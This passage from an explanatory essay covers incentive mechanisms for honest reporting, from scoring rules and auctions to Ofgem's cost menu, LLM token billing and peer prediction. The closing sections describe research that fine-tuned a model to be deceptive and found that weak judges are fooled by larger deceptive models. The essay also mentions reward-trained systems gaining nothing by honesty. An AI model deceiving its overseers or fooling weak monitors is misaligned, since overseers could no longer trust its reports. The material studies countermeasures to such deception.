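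The developer can also change the training instead of the score. The developer holds the chance of the outcome fixed while the agent improves its forecast, then updates the chance to reflect the new forecast and repeats. The agent never gets credit for moving the outcome, so it has no reason to try. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.5 produces a chance of 0.55. The next forecast is 0.55, which produces a chance of 0.575, and the forecasts eventually settle at 0.6.

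This leads to honest forecasts, but not always to good outcomes. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, three forecasts (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9) come true if the newspaper prints them. Repeated updating ends at 0.1 if it starts from 0.5 and at 0.9 if it starts from 0.7, so the starting point determines whether the bank will probably survive.

### Forecasts that choose the action

A principal can also ask for a separate forecast for each action it might take. If the forecasts affect the outcome only through the principal's choice of action, the agent can't change the outcome of a given action by changing its forecast. But the agent can still influence which action the principal takes, and only that action's forecast gets a score.

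*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). One action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the principal takes whichever the agent reports as more likely to succeed. If the agent is honest, the principal takes the first action, and the agent expects a score of 0.75 under the squared rule. If the agent claims that the first action has only a 0.2 chance of success, the principal takes the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the agent expects 0.81. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the principal always takes the action that looks best.

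Prediction markets have the same weakness when firms use them to make decisions. Robin Hanson proposed running one market per action and cancelling the bets on actions the firm doesn't take. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, imagine a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. The market puts the chance of profit at two-thirds for solar and 40 per cent for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only one-third. If the trader says so, the company will choose wind and cancel the bet on solar, and the trader will earn nothing. If the trader reports one-third for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar, the worse investment, and the trader will earn an average of 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

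### Random choices, shares and rivals

Chen and colleagues restore honesty by having the principal choose at random, giving every action some chance, and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the principal takes the better-looking action nine times in ten. The other action is taken only one time in ten, but its score is multiplied by ten, so it adds as much to the agent's expected total as if it were always taken. The agent in Othman and Sandholm's example therefore expects 0.75 + 0.81 = 1.56 if it is honest, and reporting 0.2 instead of 0.5 lowers that total by 0.09.

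They compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

The principal must sometimes take an action it has learned is worse. It can do this rarely, but if the chance is one in a thousand, it has to multiply the score by a thousand. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a partial solution in which several agents report at the same time without seeing each other's reports. Each agent may then be unsure enough about the decision that the principal doesn't need to randomise.

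In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer instead have the expert recommend an action and receive a share in the result. An expert who receives 1 per cent of the profit wants the most profitable action, however hard its outcome is to predict. The principal can also sell shares to the expert at rising prices to find out how much profit the expert expects. Suppose each share pays $1 per $1,000 of profit, and the first costs $1, the second $2 and so on. An expert who expects a profit of $7,500 buys seven shares and gains $24.50 on average. If the expert instead recommended a project with an expected profit of $5,500, it would buy five shares and gain only $12.50 on average.

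Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the principal can learn only the outcome's expected value this way. Any extra reward for forecasting the outcomes themselves would again favour predictable actions over good ones. Shares also require the principal to measure how good the outcome is. Profit may be a close enough measure for a firm, but for many uses of AI the measure would be another proxy, which an expert with a share in it would want to push up.

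Hudson's solution, which needs no measure of value, has two agents forecast the results of every action and gives each agent its own score minus the other's. Steering the principal towards a predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither agent gains. Suppose the principal believes the more favourable forecast for each action, and agent A claims that the better action has a 0.2 chance of success when the true chance is 0.5. If agent B reports honestly, the principal still takes that action, and B expects to gain 0.09 from A. If both agents report 0.2, either can gain by reporting honestly instead.

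The rule makes honest reporting an equilibrium. Unlike the payment for matching reports, it has no equilibrium in which the agents lie about the best action, but it gives them less reason to be accurate about the other actions. Hudson's main proof assumes that both agents know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption when forecasters have different information. In a toy environment, training on this rule made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) applies joint scoring to the earlier problem of choosing which outcomes to ask an expert about.

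Competition over scores doesn't stop agents from exaggerating if they care about the decision. Suppose two agents, each with a belief of 0.6, both value approval at $9, and the principal approves both if either reports at least 0.8. If one is honest, the other still loses $4 by exaggerating and gains $9 from approval, as it would alone. The honest agent also gets approval, along with the $4 its rival lost.

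## Payment rules that remove the gain from misreporting

The mayor had to know the size of the kickback to deduct it from the forecaster's fee. Other payout rules work without that knowledge because they prevent the unverifiable part of an agent's report from raising that agent's own payment. A flat fee does this because it doesn't depend on the report. A principal can also act on the report but base the payment on what other agents say or on something both sides can observe.

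### Paying by what rivals report

Suppose a principal wants a roof repaired and asks three contractors what the job would cost them. The true costs are $60, $75 and $90. If the principal hires the lowest bidder and pays its bid, the first contractor does best by bidding slightly less than it expects its rivals to bid, perhaps $74. In a second-price auction, the principal still hires the lowest bidder but pays the second-lowest bid. The first contractor then gets $75 whether it bids $60 or $74, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

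Honest bidding is a dominant strategy here. Suppose a contractor's cost is c and the lowest rival bid is m. If the contractor bids below m, it wins the job and makes a profit of m − c, whatever its exact bid. When m is above c, an honest bid earns that profit, and a higher bid either earns the same or loses the job. When m is below c, an honest bid doesn't win the job, and a lower bid either changes nothing or wins it at a loss.

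In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed the selling version, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended the idea to decisions that affect several agents. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, each agent reports what every option is worth to it. The principal picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for whatever the others lose because of that agent's report.

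For example, three departments of a firm have to share one software system, X or Y.

| Department | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | $70 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $40 |
| C | $0 | $20 |
| Total | $70 | $60 |

If all three are honest, the firm buys X. Without A, it would have bought Y, which is worth $60 to B and C together, so A pays $60 and comes out $10 ahead. B and C pay nothing because their reports don't change the decision. If B alone claims that Y is worth $100, the firm buys Y. B then pays $50 (A's $70 loss minus C's $20 gain) for a system worth only $40 to B.

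The proof is short. Let v_i(x) be the value of option x to agent i, and x* the option the principal picks. After paying, agent i is left with

v_i(x*) + (the others' reported value of x*) − (the most the others could have had without i)

Agent i's report does not affect the last term. The first two terms add up to the total that the principal maximises when agent i is honest. A false report can therefore never leave the agent better off, whatever the others report.

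The proof covers only lies by one agent at a time. If B and C both claim that Y is worth $100, Y wins by $200 to $70. Neither B nor C pays anything, because Y would have won on the other's claim alone. They get a system worth $60 to them combined for free, and A loses one worth $70.

Another difficulty is that the money paid in may not equal the money paid out. The firm can't simply share A's $60 between B and C, because B could then claim that Y is worth $45, raise A's payment to $65 and collect part of the increase. In other cases, the principal has to add money. Suppose a seller would sell a machine for $60 or more and a buyer would pay up to $100. Under the VCG rule, the buyer pays the seller's reported $60 and the seller receives the buyer's reported $100, so each trade costs the principal $40.

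The rule can also require too much information. An agent bidding on 20 contracts would have to value all 1,048,575 possible combinations. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) describes VCG rules for auctions of combinations as potentially too complex for the bidders and infeasible to compute.

Finally, the agents have to trust the principal. As Li points out, bidders in an online auction may be unable to verify that the other bidders exist. The principal with the leaking roof could see bids of $60 and $75, invent one of $61, and pay $61 instead of $75. The second price is then a self-reported number that determines what the principal pays. A contractor who expects this will go back to exaggerating its cost.

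### What the revelation principle promises

Economists looking for good payout rules often consider only rules that ask agents for their private information and make honest reporting an equilibrium. The revelation principle justifies this shortcut, since it states that one of these rules can achieve any outcome that another rule achieves in equilibrium.

Suppose two bidders want a painting, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In equilibrium, each bids half their value, so a bidder with a value of $80 bids $40. The auctioneer could instead ask bidders for their values and enter half of each reported value as their bid in the same auction. A bidder who truthfully reports $80 gets the $40 bid they would have chosen anyway, while any other report gives them a bid they had already rejected. Honest reporting is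 therefore an equilibrium, and everyone's payoff is the same as before.

The principle doesn't guarantee that honesty is an agent's best strategy whatever the others report. For example, if the rival always reports $20, a bidder with a value of $80 does best by reporting slightly more than $20. The principle also doesn't rule out other equilibria in which agents lie, and it doesn't make any new outcome possible. If no honest rule can reach a goal, no other rule can reach it in equilibrium either, so theorists often use the principle to prove that a goal can't be reached.

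The conversion also requires knowledge that principals rarely have. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, lists the conversion's assumptions. The principal must know the equilibrium, the agents' payoffs and the distribution of their private facts, a trusted party must run the rule, and agents must be able to communicate everything relevant. An auctioneer who halves the reports when the right fraction is two-thirds gives bidders a reason to inflate them.

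Dube studies a modern version of this problem, in which people tell an automated proxy what they want and it bids or acts for them. The most a user can gain by misleading the proxy is the difference between the payoff from an honest report and the payoff from the best possible report. Suppose a safety rule caps bids at 40 per cent of the reported value, but the best bid is half the true value. A user with a true value of $80 would then do best to report $100, which allows the optimal bid of $40. Dube imposed a cap of this kind on language models from five providers, and on every model an inflated report earned more than an honest one. This confirms the incentive under an artificial cap but doesn't show how often users act on it.

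### Letting the agent choose its own target

Jensen wanted to remove targets from company managers' pay so that they would stop gaming their budgets. A planned economy can't drop targets so easily, because factories have to know what their suppliers will deliver. In 1971, Soviet planners introduced a bonus that depended on a target each enterprise chose for itself. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman worked out why this bonus should lead to honest forecasts.

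Suppose an enterprise earns 0.5 for each unit it forecasts and another 0.3 for each unit it produces above the forecast, but loses 0.8 for each unit it falls short. It knows it will produce 100 units.

| Forecast | Pay for the forecast | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | +6 | 46 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 120 | 60 | −16 | 44 |

The same payment can be written as 0.5 for each unit actually produced, minus 0.2 for each unit by which the forecast is too low or 0.3 for each unit by which it is too high. A forecast can therefore only reduce the payment, even though the rule appears to reward high forecasts. The rule works with any rates, provided that a unit above the forecast earns less than a forecast unit and a missing unit costs more than a forecast unit earns. Economists call such a scheme a menu because each forecast is a different contract, and the agent reveals what it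 knows by choosing one.

An enterprise that is unsure of its output will shade its forecast. Raising the forecast by one unit gains 0.2 if output turns out higher and loses 0.3 if it turns out lower. The gain and loss balance when

0.2 × P(output is above the forecast) = 0.3 × P(output is below the forecast)

so the best forecast has a 40 per cent chance of being too high. If output is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120 units, the enterprise should forecast 96. Its expected pay is then 47.6, only 0.1 more than it would get by forecasting the average of 100.

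A planner who knows the rates can take this into account. With rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, for example, the best forecast would be the median. Weitzman suggests setting the three rates in proportion to the value of a promised unit, the value of an unexpected one, and the harm caused by a missing one. The enterprise then chooses the target that is best for the economy. But an enterprise that dislikes risk will forecast more cautiously than the formula implies.

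The planner also has to verify output, because the menu removes the gain from a false forecast but leaves a strong incentive to falsify the production figures. If an enterprise forecasts 100 units and produces 90, claiming to have produced the missing ten adds 8 to its bonus.

Even when the figures are reliable, enterprises may hold back output if planners use this year's output to set next year's terms. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In the Soviet scheme, planners first assigned a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it, then added 0.5 (at the rates used here) for each unit by which the enterprise's own target exceeded the tentative one. Suppose the tentative target is always last year's output and the bonus for meeting it stays the same. An extra unit this year then earns 0.5 now and takes 0.5 off next year's bonus, so the enterprise gains nothing by producing it.

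The Soviet rules were supposed to fix the terms for five years at a time, which would have weakened the ratchet effect without removing it. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, Snowberger (1977) began analyzing how enterprises respond when planners do adjust targets to past performance. Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but reserved judgment on how it would work in practice, noting reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding it. In later university lecture slides, Grigoriadis states that the scheme failed because of the ratchet effect.

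### A menu for British energy networks

Weitzman suggested a similar scheme for contracts in which a firm estimates its costs in advance. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, used a menu of this kind for the companies that own gas pipes and power lines. These companies are monopolies, so Ofgem decides how much each may recover from customers. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the saving. This encourages it to cut spending, but also to forecast high costs.

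Ofgem tried to make honest cost forecasts the most profitable through its Information Quality Incentive (IQI). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which hears appeals against Ofgem, describes the scheme in *British Gas Trading Limited*. Ofgem compared each company's forecast with its own estimate of efficient costs. A higher forecast raised the company's allowance by a quarter of the difference, but reduced its upfront payment and the share of any savings it could keep.

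The table shows part of the matrix for electricity distribution companies, with a company's reward in millions of pounds when Ofgem's estimate is £100m.

| Actual spending | Forecast £90m | Forecast £100m | Forecast £110m | Forecast £120m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £90m | 7.95 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| £100m | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| £110m | −5.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 |
| £120m | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 |

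In every row, the company does best if its forecast matches its spending. For example, a company that spends £100m after forecasting £110m has an allowance of £102.5m. It keeps 55 per cent of the £2.5m difference, or about £1.4m, and gets £0.1m upfront, for a total of about £1.5m. If it had forecast £100m, it would have had no saving to share but would have received £1.7m upfront.

The penalty for exaggerating was small. In the gas distribution version, a company that spent £85m after forecasting £105m earned £0.3m less than if it had forecast correctly, according to Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018).

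The matrix also treats Ofgem's estimate as fixed, although Ofgem based it partly on comparisons between the companies' own submissions. In the electricity matrix, a company with costs of £100m loses about £0.2m by forecasting £110m. It recovers this if the exaggeration raises Ofgem's estimate by as little as £0.4m, so an unverifiable forecast could still increase the company's payment. Ofgem recognised this weakness and considered a revised matrix that companies could influence less.

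Companies did forecast high. The five groups of electricity distributors that went through the IQI submitted forecasts 3.8 to 13.4 per cent above Ofgem's final estimates. That gap alone could mean that Ofgem's estimates were too low, but by 2018 Ofgem had found that companies' forecasts were also systematically higher than what they then expected to spend, by as much as 23 per cent in one group.

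Ofgem acknowledged that some of the difference could reflect genuine savings. Some allowances were also too high for other reasons. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018), a consultants' report on Ofgem's price controls, says the safety regulator gave gas networks more discretion over replacing iron mains, while their allowances still assumed the older, more expensive approach. The IQI clearly didn't produce accurate forecasts, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the error was deliberate, or how much worse the forecasts would have been without the IQI.

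Ofgem also changed the terms after companies had submitted their plans. It had promised that a company would break even if it forecast exactly Ofgem's estimate and spent that amount, but then moved the break-even point to 2.9 per cent above the estimate. The change was worth about £290m to the companies. Ofgem argued that without the change, no company would have received a reward, which would have discouraged good forecasts in future. British Gas, which pays to use the networks, argued on appeal that companies would learn to expect leniency. The CMA partly upheld this part of the appeal, and its ruling cut the networks' revenue by about £105m, according to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*.

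Ofgem decided to drop the IQI from its next round of price controls. Utility Week reported that Ofgem considered it a failure, while Ofgem (2019) presented the removal to investors as a simplification. The scheme was more complicated than it needed to be. Ofgem had shown that it could produce exactly the same rewards by ignoring the companies' forecasts when setting allowances and adjusting the upfront payments.

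In one alternative, Ofwat, the water regulator, let companies keep a larger share of savings if they submitted lower spending forecasts. This encourages low forecasts rather than honest ones. In Ofwat's matrix, a company that will spend 10 per cent more than the regulator's estimate loses 6 per cent of that estimate if it forecasts that spending honestly, but only 5 per cent if it claims it will meet the estimate.

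Under the new system, a company's share of any saving depends on how confident Ofgem is in its costs. For electricity distributors, the share could range from 15 to 50 per cent, compared with 53 to 58 per cent for most companies before (Oxera, 2021). A company gains less from inflating a forecast that Ofgem can't check, but it also has less reason to save money. Ofgem added a separate incentive for good business plans, which was still in its price controls when Oxera (2025) reviewed them.

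### Billing for tokens that customers cannot count

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token. A customer can see the text but not how the model divided it into tokens, and the same text can be divided in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

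Competition can make the temptation worse. A provider that advertises a price 20 per cent below its rival's and reports 25 per cent more tokens earns as much per answer as the rival, while attracting customers who compare only advertised prices.

Requiring providers to disclose the model's probabilities for each token would make cheating harder. Many providers let a model choose only from the smallest set of most likely next tokens whose combined probability reaches some level p. A customer who could see the probabilities could object to a reported token outside that set. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest division of a text into tokens that passes this test is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves it in every case.

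But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits some of the tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true tokens if it isn't. On answers to 600 prompts from the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the program overcharged by up to 11.2 per cent when p was 0.99, 1.8 per cent at 0.95 and 0.28 per cent at 0.90. The extra revenue could exceed the cost of the plausibility check. These figures come from settings that make a model's output unusually varied, and they measure how much a dishonest provider could overcharge without being caught, not what any provider does. A provider that discloses nothing could charge for every character as a separate token.

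The remedy is to charge for something the customer can count. Artola Velasco and colleagues consider prices that add up token by token, and prove that such a price removes the gain from misreporting only if it is linear in the number of times each character appears. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, a provider that generated the cheaper one would gain by reporting the other. Every split must therefore have the same price, including the one in which each character is its own token, so the price of the text must be the sum of the prices of its characters. If every character has the same price, this rule becomes a fixed price per character.

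Switching from per-token to per-character pricing would make a provider's profits less predictable, because its costs still depend on tokens. Suppose it charges $10 per million tokens, each million costs $8 to generate, and a token averages four characters. The equivalent price is $2.50 per million characters. At that price, a million tokens averaging five characters would bring in $12.50, but a million averaging three would bring in only $7.50, less than the $8 they cost to generate.

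Providers keep about the same average margin when the price is set this way. When Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated the change for the same Llama model, 92.4 per cent of answers remained profitable at an original margin of 20 per cent. The unprofitable answers tended to be in languages other than English, which models split into shorter tokens. The lay summary of *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* counts this as a benefit, because speakers of those languages currently pay more for the same amount of text. But the change would also give providers a reason to avoid those customers or charge them a higher rate.

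Charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making its model wordier. The customer would get a correct count of text they didn't need, which is proxy gaming without misreporting. It also doesn't help with hidden reasoning, the text some models generate before they answer, which customers pay for but can't read. Customers would have to rely on the provider's count of characters in that text, just as they do with tokens.

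An audit lets providers keep charging by the token. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) designed a statistical test for misreporting, in which a trusted outsider sends a provider one query after another and checks the reported token counts. They prove that the test eventually catches any provider that misreports, whatever its method. In their experiments, it needed fewer than about 70 answers to detect misreporting and wrongly flagged an honest provider less than 5 per cent of the time.

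The audit avoids the uneven profits that come with per-character prices, but someone has to run it, and a provider that fails it must lose more than it gained by misreporting. With per-character prices, a customer can check the bill for any visible text by counting the characters.

### Choosing without payments

The VCG rule works because each agent pays for its influence on the decision. Sometimes a principal can't charge anyone, as when a committee votes. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, without payments, honesty can be a dominant strategy for everyone only if the rule always follows the wishes of one particular agent. Their result applies when there are at least three possible outcomes, agents may rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't involve chance.

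For example, suppose five people vote on options A, B and C, and ties go to A. Two want A, two want B, and the fifth prefers C to B and B to A. If everyone votes honestly, A wins the tie with B. The fifth voter does better by voting for B, which then wins three votes to two. Another voting rule might prevent this lie, but unless it is a dictatorship, it will reward a lie in some other case.

A principal can avoid the theorem by limiting what agents care about. If each agent cares only about the prize they receive, agents can take turns choosing from the remaining prizes, or submit ranked lists and let a computer choose for them in the same order. Either way, honesty is a dominant strategy for every agent.

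### When agents don't see that honesty pays

Li tested both ways of dividing prizes on groups of four people. Each game had four prizes, worth between nothing and $1.25, and everyone could see their values. When participants submitted ranked lists, they only had to order the prizes from most to least valuable, yet 36 per cent of games ended differently than they would have with honest lists. The most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first. When participants took turns picking a prize, only 7 per cent of games ended differently than they would have if everyone had taken the most valuable prize left. In a single game with prizes worth 12 times as much, the figures were 40 per cent with lists and 8 per cent with turns.

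Auctions produced a similar difference. In a sealed second-price auction, participants submitted their bids at the same time, while in a clock auction the price rose until only one bidder was left. Bidding one's true value in the sealed auction leads to the same result as staying in the clock auction until the price reaches that value. But over the first five rounds, the second-highest bid was on average $8.04 away from the second-highest value in the sealed auction and $3.19 away in the clock auction. In the last five rounds, the average gaps were $4.99 and $1.77. The winner's expected profit under honest play was only about $4.

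Li's explanation is that bidders can see more easily in some formats than in others that honesty is their best strategy. Suppose an item is worth $10 to a bidder. While the clock price is below $10, quitting earns nothing, and staying in until $10 can't earn less. The bidder doesn't have to think about what rivals will do. In the sealed auction, a bid of $11 might win the item for $6, and a bid of $10 might win nothing. A bidder has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids to see that the extra dollar never helps.

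Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative, counting from the point where the two first differ. A clock auction has such a strategy, but a sealed auction does not. Li also proves that rules have such strategies exactly when a principal can run them by making each agent only promises that the agent could catch the principal breaking. A bidder in a clock auction can see the price at which they are agreeing to buy, while a bidder in a sealed auction has to trust the auctioneer's account of the second-highest bid.

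A later study suggests that obviousness is only part of the explanation. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that learning depends largely on how bidders see the results of earlier rounds, not only on the information those results contain.

Agents learn little from the payments, because most misreports don't reduce what they earn. A roofing contractor whose cost is $60 is worse off bidding $55 than $60 only if the lowest rival bid falls between the two. An AI system that learns from its rewards would face the same difficulty, since a lie and an honest report usually earn the same reward.

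Telling agents that honesty is best may not persuade them, and they have some reason for doubt. Google once wrongly implied that bidders in its advertising auctions could safely report their true values. Li's *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) treats the claim as an honest mistake.

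## Paying for reports that nobody can check

A proper scoring rule needs an outcome to score the report against, and the Soviet menu needed reliable output figures. Neither exists for a customer's opinion of a hotel, or for an AI system's account of what it is trying to do. But if two agents each have some information about the same fact, the principal can compare their reports.

### Predicting another rater's report

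Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser turned this comparison into a payment rule called peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005). In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Customers have a good experience with 85 per cent of purchases if the product is good and 45 per cent if it is poor. Two raters, A and B, each try it and report "good" or "bad".

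A's experience helps predict B's. The chance that B had a good experience is 71.2 per cent if A had a good one and 53.6 per cent if A had a bad one. The principal knows these figures, so it can convert A's report into a forecast of B's report and use a proper scoring rule to pay A for the forecast. The table uses the squared rule with a top payment of $1 and assumes that B is honest.

| A's experience | Chance that B reports "good" | A's expected payment if honest | A's expected payment if lying |
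|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 71.2% | $0.79 | $0.76 |
| Bad | 53.6% | $0.75 | $0.72 |

In both cases, A earns three cents more by reporting honestly, and A doesn't have to calculate anything. The same holds for B if A is honest, so the rule has a truthful equilibrium. If three cents is too little to matter, the principal can scale up all the payments.

Paying $1 whenever the two reports match would be simpler, but it rewards lying in this example. A rater who had a bad experience still thinks the other probably had a good one, so reporting "good" earns 54 cents on average and reporting "bad" earns 46. The raters can also each collect $1 by always reporting "good".

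Peer prediction doesn't remove that second temptation. If both raters always say "good", each earns 92 cents, compared with an average of 78 cents when both are honest. A rater who said "bad" instead would get only 78 cents, so always saying "good" is also an equilibrium.

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, report that when customers give yes-or-no answers and the principal compares each answer with one other, every payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has a lying equilibrium that pays more. In their example, customers rate a plumber and are paid only if their reports match, $1.54 for a positive report and $2.62 for a negative one. Honest customers earn about $1.40 on average, while customers who all agree to report negatively earn $2.62 each, however good the work was.

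They propose comparing each report with at least four others and paying more when all but one of them match. Honest reports are seldom unanimous, because even a good plumber disappoints some customers, so this rule withholds the higher payment from colluders who all file the same report. Colluders could instead agree on who will pose as the dissatisfied customer, and preventing that requires further conditions on the payments. No payment rule helps if one person controls all the accounts.

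### Surprisingly common answers

In these schemes the principal has to know how often good and poor products please people. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets the missing information from the respondents. Each gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If 30 per cent of people say yes and the average prediction was 20 per cent, every yes earns ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

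The first score is higher for answers that are more common than people expected. It works because people reasonably treat their own experience as evidence of what others experience. Suppose one of many customers rating the product in the earlier example had a bad experience, and all the others report honestly. That customer thinks there is a 79 per cent chance that the product is poor.

| The product is | Share who say "bad" | Average prediction | Score for "bad" | Score for "good" |
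|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 55% | 37.5% | 0.38 | −0.30 |
| Good | 15% | 31% | −0.73 | 0.22 |

Given the customer's beliefs, answering "bad" earns 0.15 on average and answering "good" loses 0.19. The customer therefore does best by telling the truth, even while expecting most people to say "good".

The principal no longer needs to know the probabilities, but the respondents must start with the same beliefs about them, and Prelec's proof assumes infinitely many respondents. As before, honesty is only an equilibrium, which means it is each respondent's best choice if the others are honest, but not necessarily otherwise.

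*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes a test in which experimenters could catch individual false reports. Their questionnaires asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items did not exist. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented items, and people paid by their scores made fewer such claims. Some of the improvement may have come from people thinking harder, since a false claim to recognise a plausible name can be an honest mistake.

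### Several tasks at once

When agents answer several similar questions, a principal can distinguish informative agreement from uninformative agreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh devised the first rule for this in 2013, which pays agents when their answers to the same question match and deducts money when their answers to different questions match. Raters who always say "good" match in both comparisons, so the deduction cancels the payment and they earn nothing. In the product example, honest raters agree about the same product 62.5 per cent of the time, and their ratings of two different products match 54.5 per cent of the time. At $1 per match, they earn eight cents on average.

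*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) presents a rule under which honesty is a dominant strategy. Suppose A and B each rate eight products "good" or "bad", and the principal splits the products into two groups of four. For each group, the principal multiplies the number both called "good" by the number both called "bad", then subtracts the number only A called "good" times the number only B called "good". The result is the determinant of the two-by-two table of their answers.

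| Group | Both "good" | Both "bad" | Only A "good" | Only B "good" | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The payment is the product of the two determinants, here 8. If A calls everything "good", nothing falls under "both bad" or "only B good", so both determinants are zero and A earns nothing. Agents with opposite tastes can still earn money by reporting honestly. In Kong's own example, two agents who mostly disagree have determinants of −6 and −4, so the payment is 24.

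To see why honesty is dominant, suppose A reports a share x of good experiences as bad and a share y of bad ones as good. The expected determinant is then 1 − x − y times what it would have been, and the expected payment is multiplied by

(1 − x − y)²

An agent that hides a quarter of its bad experiences keeps 56 per cent of its expected pay. A's lies multiply its expected pay by a factor that is never above one. B's behaviour can change the amount being multiplied but not the factor, so A cannot gain by lying, whatever B does. If B answers at random, A's expected pay is zero whether or not it lies.

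A flat fee would also make honesty a best choice, because every report would earn the same. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) rules out flat fees by definition, requiring honesty to earn strictly more than an uninformative report when the others are honest. Kong's rule meets this condition if the agents' experiences are suitably correlated. But an agent that swaps "good" and "bad" every time has x = y = 1 and earns as much as an honest one. High pay therefore shows that an agent's answers contain information, but not that the agent is using "good" and "bad" correctly.

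The proof also assumes that the tasks are independent and look alike in advance, that the agents do not communicate, and that each agent uses the same reporting strategy on every task. With C possible answers, there must be at least 2C tasks, so a yes-or-no question needs four and a five-star rating needs ten. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proves that no rule can offer this protection with fewer tasks. If one agent gives five-star ratings and the other answers only yes or no, every rule that offers this protection must give the first agent an expected payment of zero.

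The ban on communication matters most. Kong mentions participants who agree to answer with the first letter of the question without reading the rest. Their answers match each other's but vary from task to task, so the rule pays them as if they had done the work.

### Language models as raters

Free text has far too many possible answers for a rule that needs 2C tasks. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models by using a third model to measure how informative an answer is. Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question. The third, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then after reading it. The source earns

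log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 2 to 6 per cent, the source earns ln 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the estimate from 2 to 1 per cent, the source loses about 0.7. The participants take turns in the first two roles, and the expert can be paid by the logarithmic score so that it reports its estimates honestly. If the expert knew that all participants always gave the same answer, reading one answer wouldn't improve its prediction of another, so nobody would earn anything.

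When all the models share the same prior beliefs about the answers, it is an equilibrium for all of them to be honest, and no other equilibrium pays any of them more. This is weaker than Kong's dominance result, because a source may do better by lying if the target lies too. A second theorem allows beliefs to differ. If there are enough participants and experts, all drawn independently from the same population, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that a participant can gain very little by lying when everyone else is honest.

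To test the rule, Qiu and colleagues first made a model deceptive by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it helped train. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a model with seven billion parameters judge the answers directly. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the result.

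They take this as a sign that the score stands up to optimisation, but the test was mild. The pairs were fixed before training, so the model couldn't try out new answers on the expert and learn which ones fooled it. Three of the four models that supplied the answers had also been told to be honest.

### When a weak expert does better

Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction scores separated honest from deceptive answers better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still did so when the participants were more than 100 times its size. Stronger models can normally fool a weak judge easily, and models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

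They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who has to predict what a defendant will say, with help from an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the informant, so an honest informant helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage. The informant's score therefore depends more on honesty when the juror is weak.

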